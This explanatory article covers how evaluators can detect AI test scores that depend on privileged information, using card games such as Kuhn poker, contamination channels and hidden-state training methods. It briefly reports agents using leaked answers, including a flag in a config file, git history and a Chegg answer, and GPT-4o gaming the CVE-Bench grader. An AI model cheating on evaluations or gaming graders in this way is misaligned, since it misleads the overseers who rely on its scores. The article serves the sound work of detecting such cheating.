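# Detecting when an AI system's performance depends on information it should not have

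## What information is a tested AI system allowed to use?

Developers, governments and buyers judge AI systems largely by their test scores. In every test, the designers give the system some material, such as a question, a hand of cards or a faulty computer program, and withhold other material, such as the answer key, the opponent's cards or the repair a human programmer wrote. A high score is good evidence of ability only if the system used only the material it was given. Evaluators, who run these tests and interpret the results, have repeatedly caught systems using other information.

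Suppose two programs each play 10,000 hands of a simple card game against the same opponent and finish with the same winnings. The first infers the opponent's hidden card from the betting, because this opponent's bets give strong hands away. The second receives the hidden card directly, because a fault in the game software copies both players' cards into its input. Their winnings alone can't distinguish them, but repairing the fault may make the second program's results collapse, while the first will perform as before. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways leaked test material distorts scores, describes the same problem with two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and one by using the answer key. The problem is harder with AI because evaluators usually cannot inspect a system's training data.

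*Privileged information* is information that bears on the right answer or action and that the test's designers meant to withhold from the system. The opponent's card meets both conditions. The ranking of the cards also bears on every decision, but it isn't privileged because the designers didn't mean to withhold it. A *channel* is any route by which privileged information reaches the system, such as training data, a file on the test machine, a web search, or a software fault like the one above.

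### A game with three cards

Card games let us define these ideas exactly, because their rules specify what each player may know. Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950, is small enough to analyze completely. The deck has three cards: a king, a queen and a jack, from highest to lowest. Two players each put an ante of 1 into the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then either checks, which costs nothing, or bets 1. If player 1 checks, player 2 has the same choice. Only one bet is allowed per hand, and the other player can either call by matching it or fold by giving up the pot. The betting can therefore go five ways.

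| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 |
| checks | bets | folds | player 2 wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

The *hidden state* consists of the facts about the current situation that a player may not observe. For player 1, it is player 2's card, which also determines the face-down card. Metzner and Zwillinger (2020), in *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection*, studied a player who peeks at the face-down card. This reveals the opponent's card, so the cheat plays the hand with complete information. The cheat can still lose, because a player with the jack loses every showdown.

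An *information set* contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, given everything the player has legitimately observed. Suppose player 1 picks up the jack and has not yet acted. The information set has two members:

- player 1 holds the jack and player 2 holds the queen;
- player 1 holds the jack and player 2 holds the king.

Metzner and Zwillinger count 24 decision points in the whole game. These form 12 information sets, because each decision point looks the same as exactly one other to the player who must act.

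A player's observations include more than the cards in hand. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) separates private observations, such as a player's own cards in poker, from public ones, such as the shared cards and everyone's betting. Observations from earlier in the game also count. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, players cannot see the opponent's pieces and may inspect only a three-by-three patch of the board each turn. The information set contains every arrangement of the enemy pieces that fits all the inspections and captures so far. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) describes a program for this game that receives the opponent's name as one of its observations. A program that recalls how a named opponent usually plays is therefore using permitted information.

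The members of an information set look alike, but they need not be equally likely, and Bertram and colleagues trained their networks to estimate how likely each one is. A *belief* is such an assignment of probabilities to the members of the set. Kuhn poker lets us calculate beliefs by hand. In optimal play, player 2 answers a check by betting every king, no queens and a third of the jacks. If player 1 holds the queen, checks and then faces a bet, player 2 has either the king or the jack. The two were equally likely before the bet, so the probability of the king is now

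(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

The inference is even stronger when player 1 holds the jack. Player 2 must then have the king or the queen, and an optimal player never bets a queen after a check, so player 1 can be certain that player 2 has the king without seeing it. The rules would still allow player 2 to bet with a queen, so the information set still contains both possibilities, and only player 1's belief has changed. A program can therefore act as if it knew a hidden card without having had access to it.

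A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation the player may face. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field in which programs learn from rewards, writes the policy of player i in a partly observed game as π(a | h), where a is the action and h is the player's own history of actions and observations. The hidden state does not appear in the formula, so the policy must assign the same action probabilities to any two situations that have produced the same history.

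### The independence condition

The definition of a policy leads directly to a requirement that an evaluator can check:

P(action | information set, hidden state) = P(action | information set)

Once the information set is fixed, the system's choices should not vary with the hidden state. This is the *independence condition*. A system can meet it and still be unpredictable. Good poker players randomise, for example, which meets the condition as long as their randomness is unrelated to the cards they cannot see.

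Player 1 can play optimally while bluffing with the jack at any fixed rate from zero to one third. An honest player who chooses a rate of one in five bluffs that often whether player 2 has the queen or the king. A player who sees player 2's card can do better by betting two jacks in five against the queen, when player 2 may fold, and none against the king, when player 2 never will. The overall bluffing rate is still one in five, so an evaluator has to split the hands by player 2's card to find the difference.

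The condition can also produce a false alarm if the evaluator gets the information set wrong. Suppose player 1 bets every king, no queens and a third of the jacks, which is one of the optimal ways to play. Player 2 holds the queen, calls a third of all bets and checks after every check. Player 2 then puts a second chip into the pot in one hand out of three when player 1 has the king, but in only one out of nine when player 1 has the jack. This difference arises only because player 2 responds to the betting, which depends on player 1's card. Among the hands in which player 1 bet, player 2 calls a third of the time against either card. An evaluator who left the betting out of the information set would mistake the difference for a leak. Evaluators therefore need a full list of what the system could legitimately observe before they apply the condition.

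A genuine violation shows that information about the hidden state somehow reached the system. A pass is weaker evidence that none did, because the system may have received the opponent's card and ignored it, or there may have been too few hands to reveal a weak effect.

### Questions that fix their own answers

In poker, the dealer could have given player 2 a different card without changing what player 1 sees. Forecasting has the same kind of uncertainty, because the evidence available on the day of the forecast is consistent with more than one outcome. A mathematics question lacks this uncertainty because the question determines the answer. For example, 17 × 24 can only be 408.

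The independence condition is useless in such a deductive task. If the question determines the answer, knowing the answer adds no information beyond the question, so the two sides of the equation are equal for every system, including one that copies from the key. Comparing many questions does not help either, because a perfect reasoner and a system that copies will both match the correct answer every time. The evaluator might object that this particular system is too weak to have worked the answers out, but the test is supposed to establish how strong the system is.

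One way around the problem is to use tasks that reasoning alone cannot solve. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built new programming tasks whose correct behaviour depends on private information that nobody can derive from the task description. Singh then trained pairs of adapters, small sets of additional weights for a language model, so that each family of tasks appeared in the training of only one adapter in the pair. Exposure raised accuracy in every combination of model and subject area. Better reasoning cannot explain this gain, because it could not have revealed the private information.

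Many practical tests involve both details that can be deduced from the task and details that can't. For example, a programmer can deduce from a bug report and the surrounding code what a repair must achieve, but not the maintainer's choice of variable names or the wording of a comment. A system that produces a working repair may be good at programming, but one that also reproduces an odd comment word for word has probably seen that repair before.

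### Three times at which a channel can open

Channels differ most usefully in when they open, since this decides what an evaluator can still do about them.

An AI system can first gain information it should not have during training. *Training contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the field has no unified definition, and extends the term to contamination after a model's release. Information from the test can also enter training without any test item being copied. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected errors that affected 329 papers in 17 scientific fields. In some cases, researchers used the training and test data together to fill in missing values or choose variables. The test data then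 influenced the finished model even though the researchers never trained it on a test case. An evaluator working after training cannot remove that influence, and can only change the test or estimate how much the results were affected.

The test environment can also contain information the system should not use. This matters most for agents, systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran agents on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. CAISI found that agents had discovered a flag accidentally included in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real past faults in open-source software, other evaluators found a leak in the git history, the log of every change to a project's code.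 The log included changes made after the point at which the task was set, so an agent could read about later versions of the code it was supposed to repair. Evaluators can delete such files if they know about them.

A search during the test can also bring the answer in from outside. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that browse the web before answering medical questions, and graded what the agents found by severity:

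- Metadata leakage: the search returns addresses that point to the test itself, such as a page that hosts the dataset.
- Question-context leakage: the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the article from which somebody wrote it, but no answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the retrieved text has both the question and its correct answer.

In one example, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research found the correct option on Chegg, a homework-help website, dropped its line of reasoning and gave that answer. Metadata leakage is a sign that the answer may be one click away, but it contains no privileged information in the strict sense, because the name of a dataset does not help to diagnose a patient. The middle grade is harder to judge. A research agent should look for articles that discuss the disease in question, and such an article is a problem only when it is the source of the question.

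The same answer can reach a system by more than one of these routes. Once a test is published, an agent can find it through search, and later models can be trained on it.

### Finding the answer and fooling the grader

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines two behaviors that CAISI treats as evaluation cheating. *Solution contamination* occurs when a model gains access to information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. *Grader gaming* occurs when a model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring and gets a high score without doing the task as intended. CAISI searched its own past runs and found successful examples of both, mostly at low rates.

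CAISI's standard for "improperly" is that the information goes beyond both what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up a fix that hasn't been written yet. Solution contamination, as CAISI defines it, happens during the test. Unlike training contamination, it can therefore affect a test that is newer than the model.

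In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o gamed the grader. It was supposed to use a particular vulnerability to trap a server in an endless loop, but instead it sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring software checked only whether the server still responded, so it recorded a success. The score was wrong, but the agent had received no secret information, so searching for a leak would not have explained the error. A single run can involve both privileged information and grader gaming, as when an agent finds the grader's concealed test values and writes them straight into its program.

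In CAISI's *Background* to these cases, the evaluator's intention determines what is allowed, whether or not the model broke a written rule or could have known that one existed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead focuses on conduct, defining cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI counts failed attempts and does not take an attempt to imply deceit. A failed search for the answer is therefore cheating by AISI's definition, although it leaves the score unchanged. A model that recites an answer from its training data has taken no forbidden action, but its score may be worthless. AISI's definition is more useful for judging what a model might do with somebody's computer, but the effect on the measurement matters more than the conduct when judging where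 a score came from.

### Exposure, use and dependence

Saying a system "had the answers" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. *Exposure* means the information was available, *use* means it affected the output, and *dependence* means the score would have been lower without it.

When the card program with the faulty input plays as player 1, it receives the opponent's card on every hand, so its exposure to the leak is constant. If it holds the king and faces a bet, it calls because the king cannot lose, and the leaked card makes no difference. If it holds the jack and the leaked card is a queen, it bets to try to make the opponent fold, where a player without the leak would usually have checked. The program has used the information in this case, but whether its score depends on the leak is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the opponent plays. The bluffs make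 money against an opponent who often folds a queen. If the opponent never folds one, each bluff loses 2 where a check would have lost 1, and the program would score better without the leak if it makes no other use of it.

Dependence is thus a comparison between two versions of the same test:

dependence = expected score with the information − expected score without it

The system and the tasks have to be the same in both terms. The second term is usually the difficult one because nobody has observed it.

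Experiments with language models support this distinction. *Data Contamination* (2022) compared how models performed on test examples that had appeared, with their labels, in the training text and on examples that had not. It used the difference to measure what it calls exploitation. It measured memorization separately, by testing how well the models could fill in a label that had been blanked out. A model could memorize a label and still perform no better on the task. Singh similarly criticizes contamination research in general for usually checking whether test material appeared in training without establishing how much it changed the score. Proof of exposure is therefore a reason to investigate a score, but it does not show what the correct score would have been.

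### Knowledge that a system may bring along

Most of what a model has learned before a test is legitimate for it to use. A poker program may have learned from millions of practice hands to bluff occasionally with a jack. That knowledge applies to every deal and does not reveal the card the opponent holds now. Anatomy learned before a medical exam is legitimate for the same reason. Such general knowledge is relevant to the right answer, but it is not privileged, because the test's designers did not mean to withhold it.

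However, the information a system may use depends on what the test is meant to show. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, without any tools, still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. Broad knowledge of the world can be enough to do this, even if a model never saw the test in training. Such answers would be legitimate in a general knowledge quiz, but they are weak evidence of skill at searching, because an agent may already know the answer and use the web only to confirm it. BrowseComp relied on obscurity to keep models from knowing the answers. To withhold the necessary facts deliberately, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-noticed facts from the preceding 90 days. Without tools, every model they tested scored below 2% on these questions.

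Medical researchers have dealt with the same question for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted whether patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. That input would not exist for a new patient who has not yet seen a doctor, but it might be proper for filling in gaps in old hospital records. They ask researchers to justify each choice of input rather than offering a general list of forbidden ones, because the judgement depends on the problem and on knowledge of the field.

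A similar issue arises when a dataset contains several samples from the same person. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) discusses recordings of brain activity cut into short segments. If segments from one person are in both the training and test data, a model can do better on the test because it was trained on that person's data. This is acceptable if the finished device will serve people whose recordings it already has, but it is a serious defect if the developer claims that the device works on new people. For that claim, 600 segments from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases.

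An evaluator has to decide what a test is meant to show before listing the information the system may use. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining in advance the precise ability that a test should measure. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Writing the rules can be awkward. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how its instructions for CVE-Bench once barred agents from looking up any additional details about the vulnerability. That was too strict, because human security researchers routinely download the source code of the software they are examining. The new rule allows the source code but forbids published analyses of the vulnerability and ready-made attack code. CAISI now runs its programming tests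 offline, while its security tests let agents install software and visit a list of approved websites.

Evaluators may allow different information on the same benchmark without anyone noticing. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation. It learned of the difference by reading the other evaluators' transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.

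## Does planning or training with the hidden cards visible count as cheating?

Programs for bridge, mahjong and similar games often plan as if every card lay face up. Many also learned from practice deals in which part of the software received the other players' cards. Neither practice is cheating in itself, because the independence condition requires only that the hidden cards in the game under test not influence the program's choices in that game. However, changing a single input can make such a program cheat.

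### Planning over imagined deals

*Perfect-information Monte Carlo search* (PIMC) adapts methods built for open games, such as chess, to games with hidden cards. Sturtevant (2011), in *Lecture 10*, part of a university course on game-playing AI, describes the method, which comes down to four steps:

1. Deal out the unseen cards at random, in a way that fits everything the player has observed.
2. Solve that deal as if everybody could see all the cards, and note the value of each move the player could make now.
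3. Repeat this for many deals, or for all of them if there are few.
4. Average the values for each move and play the move with the highest average.

In Kuhn poker, suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 has bet. Player 1 must have the king or the jack, so the program can examine both deals.

| Player 1's card | Value of folding | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|
| king | −1 | −2 |
| jack | −1 | 2 |
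| average | −1 | 0 |

The program calls, and it does so whichever card player 1 really has. The real deal is always one of the two it examines, but nothing marks it as the real one. In general, let I be the information set, h the true hidden state and s the collection of deals that the program samples. If the program draws s using only I and its own random numbers, then

P(action | I, h) = Σₛ P(s | I) × P(action | I, s)

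The right-hand side does not contain h, so the program meets the independence condition.

A program that searches the true deal can use the same solving code. When it holds the queen, it folds if player 1 bets with a king and calls if player 1 bets with a jack. If player 1 bets with every king and a third of the jacks, three bets in four come from a king. The cheating program then loses a quarter of a chip on average when it faces a bet (3/4 × −1 + 1/4 × 2). An honest player with the queen loses one chip on average, whether it calls or folds.

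That comparison also shows a weakness in the honest program, which treated the king and the jack as equally likely even though player 1's bet makes the king three times as likely. Sturtevant lists wrong probabilities among the method's drawbacks. A program can reduce this problem by sampling the more likely deals more often.

### Two errors that more samples cannot correct

Even with the right probabilities, solving each deal separately can lead to errors. Frank and Basin (1996) identified two kinds that Perfect Information Monte Carlo search (PIMC) can make no matter how many deals it examines, in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, a study of bridge published in a journal in 1998. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) credit the analysis to them.

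*Strategy fusion* occurs when the search assumes the player can make different choices in situations that the player cannot tell apart. A guessing game with the same structure as Long and colleagues' example illustrates this. A face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. The player can stop and collect half a chip, or go on and name the card's colour, winning one chip if right and losing one if wrong.

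| Plan | Card is red | Card is black |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| go on and name red | 1 | −1 |
| go on and name black | −1 | 1 |

PIMC solves the red deal and finds that going on wins 1, because with the card face up the player would name red. It solves the black deal and again finds a win of 1. The average is 1, which beats the half chip for stopping, so the program goes on. It must then name a colour without having seen the card, and on average it wins nothing. The search took the best guess in each deal and averaged the results, when it should have averaged each guess over the deals and then taken the best:

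- PIMC's value for going on: (1 + 1)/2 = 1
- true value of going on: the larger of (1 − 1)/2 and (−1 + 1)/2, which is 0

The error does not always lead to a worse move. If stopping lost a chip instead, PIMC would correctly choose to go on while still overestimating the value of doing so.

The same flaw makes the program undervalue information. Suppose the player could pay a tenth of a chip to look at the card before naming its colour. Paying to look is the best plan, with a value of 0.9. PIMC never pays, because it solves every deal with the card already face up. Sturtevant notes that the method does not account for the value of seeking or hiding information.

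*Non-locality* occurs when the value of a position depends on parts of the game tree outside the play that follows it. Ordinary search examines only the play that follows, but an opponent with private information may have steered the game to this position because of what they know. Suppose an opponent has looked at the red or black card and moves first. The opponent can end the game, winning 1 if the card is red and losing 1 if it is black, or pass the turn to the player, who names a colour for the same stakes as before.

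If the card is red, the opponent ends the game and takes the certain win. If it is black, ending the game would lose, so the opponent passes. The player therefore gets a turn only when the card is black, and should always name black. PIMC samples red and black equally often, so each guess wins in half the sampled deals, and it picks at random. It wins nothing on average, whereas a player who considered why the opponent passed would win 1 every time.

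Weighting the deals by how the opponent would have acted corrects this example, but each sampled deal still assumes that the opponent can see the player's cards too. That assumption rules out bluffing. When a PIMC program holds the jack in Kuhn poker, the opponent in every deal it solves knows about the jack and calls, so a bluff always appears to lose 2, while a check loses 1.

### Why the method still plays well

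Long and colleagues set out to explain why PIMC had produced expert-level programs even though its critics were right about its errors. GIB, a bridge program introduced in 1998, got most of its strength from PIMC. By 2001 it had a reputation as the strongest bridge program in the world, roughly equal to human experts.

To find out when the errors matter, Long and colleagues generated artificial two-player games, each eight moves deep, and varied three properties:

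- Leaf correlation is the probability that a player's last choice makes no difference to the result.
- Bias measures how far those settled endings favour one player.
- The disambiguation factor measures how quickly information sets shrink as play goes on.

PIMC played 10,000 generated games for each combination of settings, each game twice, against an optimal opponent. It did worst when leaf correlation was low, probably because the search then evaluates positions as if the decisive choice will come at the end, when the cards are known, and so treats its early moves as unimportant. PIMC improved greatly as the disambiguation factor approached 1, because all hidden information is soon revealed in such games.

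Long and colleagues also measured these properties in real games. In skat and hearts, where players reveal a card with every play, leaf correlation ranged from 0.8 to almost 1 and the disambiguation factor was close to 0.6. In artificial games with similar values, PIMC lost only about 0.1 points a game to optimal play, on a scale from −1 to 1. Skat endgames supported the prediction. With three tricks left, about 15% of deals were still undecided, and PIMC lost an average of 0.42 tournament points to errors in each of them. Over a typical tournament of 180 deals, this adds up to about 11 points, while luck and other factors produce a standard deviation of 778. A strong record at skat or bridge is therefore not evidence that a PIMC program has access to the real cards.

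Kuhn poker is much less favourable to PIMC. Its leaf correlation is 0.5 and its disambiguation factor is 0, since nobody shows a card before the end. PIMC still did as well against an optimal opponent as an optimal player would. But as player 2 it calls every bet with a queen, so an opponent who knows this can beat it by betting only with kings and never bluffing. PIMC then loses a sixth of a chip per hand, where optimal play would win at least an eighteenth. A program that could see the real cards would not be predictable in this way, because it would fold the queen whenever player 1 had the king.

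### Oracle teachers and students

PIMC requires software that can redeal the hidden cards, and many commercial games do not allow this. *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (Boney, Ilin and colleagues, 2020) covers two such games. In Clash Royale, two players attack each other's towers using cards from hidden decks. In Pommerman, four players lay bombs on a grid where some useful items are hidden.

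Boney and colleagues used an *oracle*, a component with access to the full hidden state. Theirs was a planner that compared moves by running the game forward from its true position, and they say that it cheats. They used it to train a second program, the student, which received only what a player may observe and learned to predict the oracle's moves. The student cannot violate the independence condition at play time if the oracle is absent and the student does not receive the hidden state.

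The student did poorly when it learned by copying recordings of the oracle's games. Boney and colleagues got better results with DAgger, a method in which the student plays the practice games itself and the oracle supplies the move it would have made in each position the student reaches. In Pommerman, against three copies of a rule-based program, the student won 17.4% of games after copying recordings and 23.3% with DAgger. The rule-based program won 19.2% against copies of itself. Each figure comes from 400 games, so the DAgger student's lead over the rule-based program could be due to chance.

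The Clash Royale results were clearer. After only 300 training battles, the student won about 71% of its games against a program that had learned from 76 million frames of human play. The oracle beat the student in 93% of games. But the oracle also searched thousands of possible continuations during play, while the student only ran a neural network, so this gap doesn't show how much the hidden information helped. To measure that, an evaluator would have to give both programs the same search and change only their access to the cards.

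### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Imitation has a limit that no amount of training removes. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024), in *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets*, describe it formally for the related task of evaluating positions. Let x be what the student can observe and h what it cannot. The teacher's answer is a function f(x, h). The student needs a function g(x) that matches it, but the same x can occur with two different values of h and so with two different answers. No g can match both. The most a student can learn is an average over the possibilities:

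g(x) = Σₕ P(h | x) × f(x, h)

An average can evaluate a position well and still be a bad guide to action. In the guessing game, an oracle that sees the card always goes on and names the right colour. A student that copies it also learns to go on every time, but names each colour in half of its games. It wins nothing on average, although it could have had half a chip for stopping. Because the oracle never has a reason to stop or to pay for a look at the card, the student never learns to do either, and so inherits strategy fusion from the oracle.

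Imitation works better when the teacher's choice depends mainly on facts the student can observe or infer. Boney and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the oracle's choices is not optimal, but they found it effective in their games. For example, a student playing Clash Royale could learn to place sturdy troops in front of weaker ones, because that tactic works against many hidden hands.

Training with hidden information was harder in mahjong. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Suphx*, trained an oracle that could see the other three players' tiles and the tiles still to be drawn. At a typical decision in mahjong, more than 10⁴⁸ hidden states are consistent with what a player can see. Training a normal agent simply to imitate the finished oracle did not work well, because the oracle's play was far beyond what an agent with ordinary information could reproduce. In preliminary experiments,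 training the two together while limiting how much their play could differ worked much better. The limit presumably discouraged the oracle from making moves that only the hidden tiles could justify.

### Removing the hidden cards before play

For the final version of Suphx, Li and colleagues trained the oracle itself to play without hidden information by gradually removing that information. At each stage of training, the network received all the permitted inputs and a random selection of the hidden ones. The probability of keeping each hidden input started at 1 and fell to 0. Training then continued for a while without hidden inputs, with smaller updates to the network to keep training stable.

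In tests, Suphx was stronger when trained with this technique than without it. Suphx then played 5,760 games on Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong website, and reached an average rating of 8.74 dan. In the same room, top human players averaged 7.46 and the two best earlier programs averaged about 6.6.

*PerfectDou* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used the hidden cards in training but never gave them to the network that chooses moves. The system plays dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" cooperate against a "landlord" and each side tries to empty a hand first. Its policy network chooses the cards to play, and its value network estimates how a position will turn out. Training compares the result of each move with the value network's estimate and makes better-than-expected moves more likely. Only the value network received all three hands, and it takes no part in real games.

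Yang and colleagues also used the hidden hands to calculate a training reward based on how few plays each side needed to get rid of its cards. They then removed each use of the hidden hands in turn and played the resulting versions against DouZero, the previous best program, over 100,000 deals.

| Use of hidden hands in training | Games won | Points per game |
|---|---|---|
| value network and reward | 52.4% | 0.014 |
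| reward only | 48.6% | −0.057 |
| value network only | 54.0% | −0.201 |
| neither | 34.6% | −0.709 |

Using the hidden hands in either way made the program much stronger, and combining the two gave the best score in points. All four versions had only permitted information during the matches, so the differences come from how well they had learned. The first row is more impressive because DouZero had trained on about ten times as many samples.

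Yang and colleagues did not give DouZero the hidden hands as an input because DouZero would then have been cheating. It picks its moves by comparing the values its network predicts, so any input to that network during a game affects its play. The same input is harmless in PerfectDou's value network because the developers leave that network out of the finished player. An evaluator who finds a network with hidden-card inputs therefore has to find out whether that network helps choose moves during the test.

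### Superhuman Stratego and MAPLE

More recent systems combine training on the hidden state with search over guesses about it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and a piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. Ataraxos, which cost less than $8,000 to train, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

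Ataraxos learned by playing itself, and its developers then trained a separate belief network on those games to predict the opponent's pieces from what one player can observe. Self-play games record the true pieces, so training can correct each prediction. In a real game, the program has no such record. It samples possible arrangements from the belief network, plays each candidate move forward from them, and adjusts its choice according to the results. Its move network plays both sides in these simulations using only what each side could observe, so, unlike in PIMC, the simulated players cannot tailor their moves to the hidden pieces.

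Sokota and colleagues measured how much the search and the learned beliefs contributed, using Elo, a rating scale based on game results. Ataraxos rated 2095 without search. Search raised its rating to 2148 when it used arrangements drawn as if the opponent had played at random, and to 2218 when it used the learned beliefs. Good guesses about hidden pieces therefore seem to explain part of its strength, though the uncertainty ranges of the last two ratings overlap slightly. Human opponents said that Ataraxos felt uncannily lucky because its gambles always seemed to succeed. Players might also say this of a program that could see their pieces, so the impression alone is not evidence of a leak.

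The same methods also beat PerfectDou at dou dizhu, by about 0.2 points per game.

*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) tackled strategy fusion more directly. Its baseline was a PIMC version of AlphaZero, which combines tree search with neural networks to play chess and Go. The baseline builds a separate search tree for each sampled position, while MAPLE samples five positions and builds one tree for all of them. MAPLE applies each sequence of moves to every sampled position where those moves are legal, and averages the network's evaluations of the results. In the guessing game, such a tree would value "name red" and "name black" at 0 each, so the program would stop and collect its half chip.

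MAPLE also learns which positions to sample. For each move, it generates 50 candidates that fit the observations, and a network selects the five that best match the history of the game. That network learned from the true positions in self-play, and the true position is again unavailable in a real game.

The researchers tested MAPLE on Phantom Go and Dark Hex, versions of Go and Hex in which players cannot see the opponent's stones. All programs faced the same pool of opponents.

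| Program | Phantom Go wins | Dark Hex wins |
|---|---|---|
| PIMC baseline | 59.0% | 67.9% |
| one tree, random sampling | 76.9% | 60.8% |
| one tree, learned sampling | 88.5% | 82.2% |

The shared tree helped in Phantom Go even with random sampling, but in Dark Hex the program improved only when it also chose its samples well. It remains unclear how much of MAPLE's gain comes from reducing strategy fusion, and the researchers leave that measurement to future work.

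### What to check where the game meets the player

All these systems had the true hidden state somewhere in their training software. An evaluator has to make sure that none of this hidden information reaches the part that chooses moves in the test, and the best place to check is the interface that passes information from the game to the player.

An evaluator can start by checking the list of inputs. PerfectDou's policy network takes 23 tables of cards and 6 single numbers, while its value network takes 25 tables and 8 numbers. The four extra inputs are the other two players' hands and the minimum number of plays each of those hands needs. Those minimums name no card, but they would still leak hidden information if the policy network received them. The policy network is allowed to receive the combined set of unplayed cards, because any player could work it out from their own hand and the cards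 on the table. If a network had hidden inputs during training, as Suphx did, the evaluator should confirm that the final version lacks them or always receives blanks in their place.

A program that searches ahead needs a copy of the game to try moves in. If it simply duplicates the live game, the copy includes the real hidden cards, and the planner can benefit from them without ever reading them directly. Boney and colleagues' oracle gained information about its opponent's deck because the cards appeared when it ran the game forward. The order of the undealt cards can leak in the same way, even if the program has properly randomised the opponents' hands. To prevent these leaks, the program must redeal everything the player has not observed, including future draws, before it simulates any moves.

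The earlier argument that PIMC doesn't cheat assumed that its sampled deals were unrelated to the true deal. That assumption can fail if the dealer and the player share a random number generator or use the same seed, because the sampled deals may then match the real one far more often than they should. The test deals must also be new, since a program that trained on them could have learned the hidden cards along with the visible ones.

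Even a list of legal moves can reveal hidden information. In Phantom Go, a player discovers an invisible stone by trying to play on an occupied point and having the referee say that the move is illegal. If the software computes the legal moves from the true board and sends the player the full list, it reveals where hidden stones are before the player has tried a move.

The evaluator can close most of these routes at once by running the player as a separate program that receives only a recorded stream of permitted observations. Playing on an outside website, as Suphx and Ataraxos did, helps in a similar way because the developers do not control the game. However, the evaluator still has to inspect what the site sends. Some software sends the whole position to every player and just leaves the hidden part off the screen, so a program can still read it.

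## Can a score be too good for the information available?

Evaluators often cannot inspect the software that connects a game to its player, but they may still be able to calculate a *score ceiling*, the highest expected score a player can reach using only the permitted information. If a player's average stays above the ceiling over enough games, either the player had other information or one of the assumptions behind the ceiling is wrong.

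Winnings can show which of the two card programs described at the start sees the opponent's card when they play an opponent with no habits to exploit. The opponent in that example revealed its strong hands through its bets, so the programs' winnings could not show which one saw the card.

### Why honest play cannot beat the value of the game

The proof applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(s, t) be player 1's average winnings when player 1 uses strategy s and player 2 uses strategy t. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, s* and t*, such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Player 1's average in equilibrium is the *value* of the game, v. Since player 1 cannot gain by abandoning s*,

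u(s, t*) ≤ u(s*, t*) = v for every permitted strategy s.

A game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value. If s′ and t′ form another one, then

u(s*, t*) ≤ u(s*, t′) ≤ u(s′, t′).

The first step holds because t* is player 2's best reply to s*, and the second because s′ is player 1's best reply to t′. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the values are equal.

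The permitted strategies are all those that choose actions using only the information set. They may randomise and use the memory of earlier hands, but that memory doesn't help because player 2 uses t* afresh in every hand. A player who sees the hidden card has further strategies, such as betting a jack against a queen and checking it against a king, and the proof doesn't limit how well those can score.

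### The ceiling in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. Facing a bet, player 2 calls with every king, a third of the queens and no jacks. After a check, player 2 bets every king, no queens and a third of the jacks. The table gives player 1's average result for each sensible plan against this strategy.

| Player 1's card | Plan | Against king | Against queen | Against jack | Average |
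|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | bet | | 4/3 | 1 | 7/6 |
| king | check, then call | | 1 | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| queen | bet | −2 | | 1 | −1/2 |
| queen | check, then call | −2 | | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| queen | check, then fold | −1 | | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| jack | bet | −2 | 0 | | −1 |
| jack | check, then fold | −1 | −1 | | −1 |

An honest player 1 must choose one row for each card. The best rows for the three cards average 7/6, −1/3 and −1, and the mean of those is −1/18. This is the value of the game, so even a perfect honest player 1 loses slightly on average.

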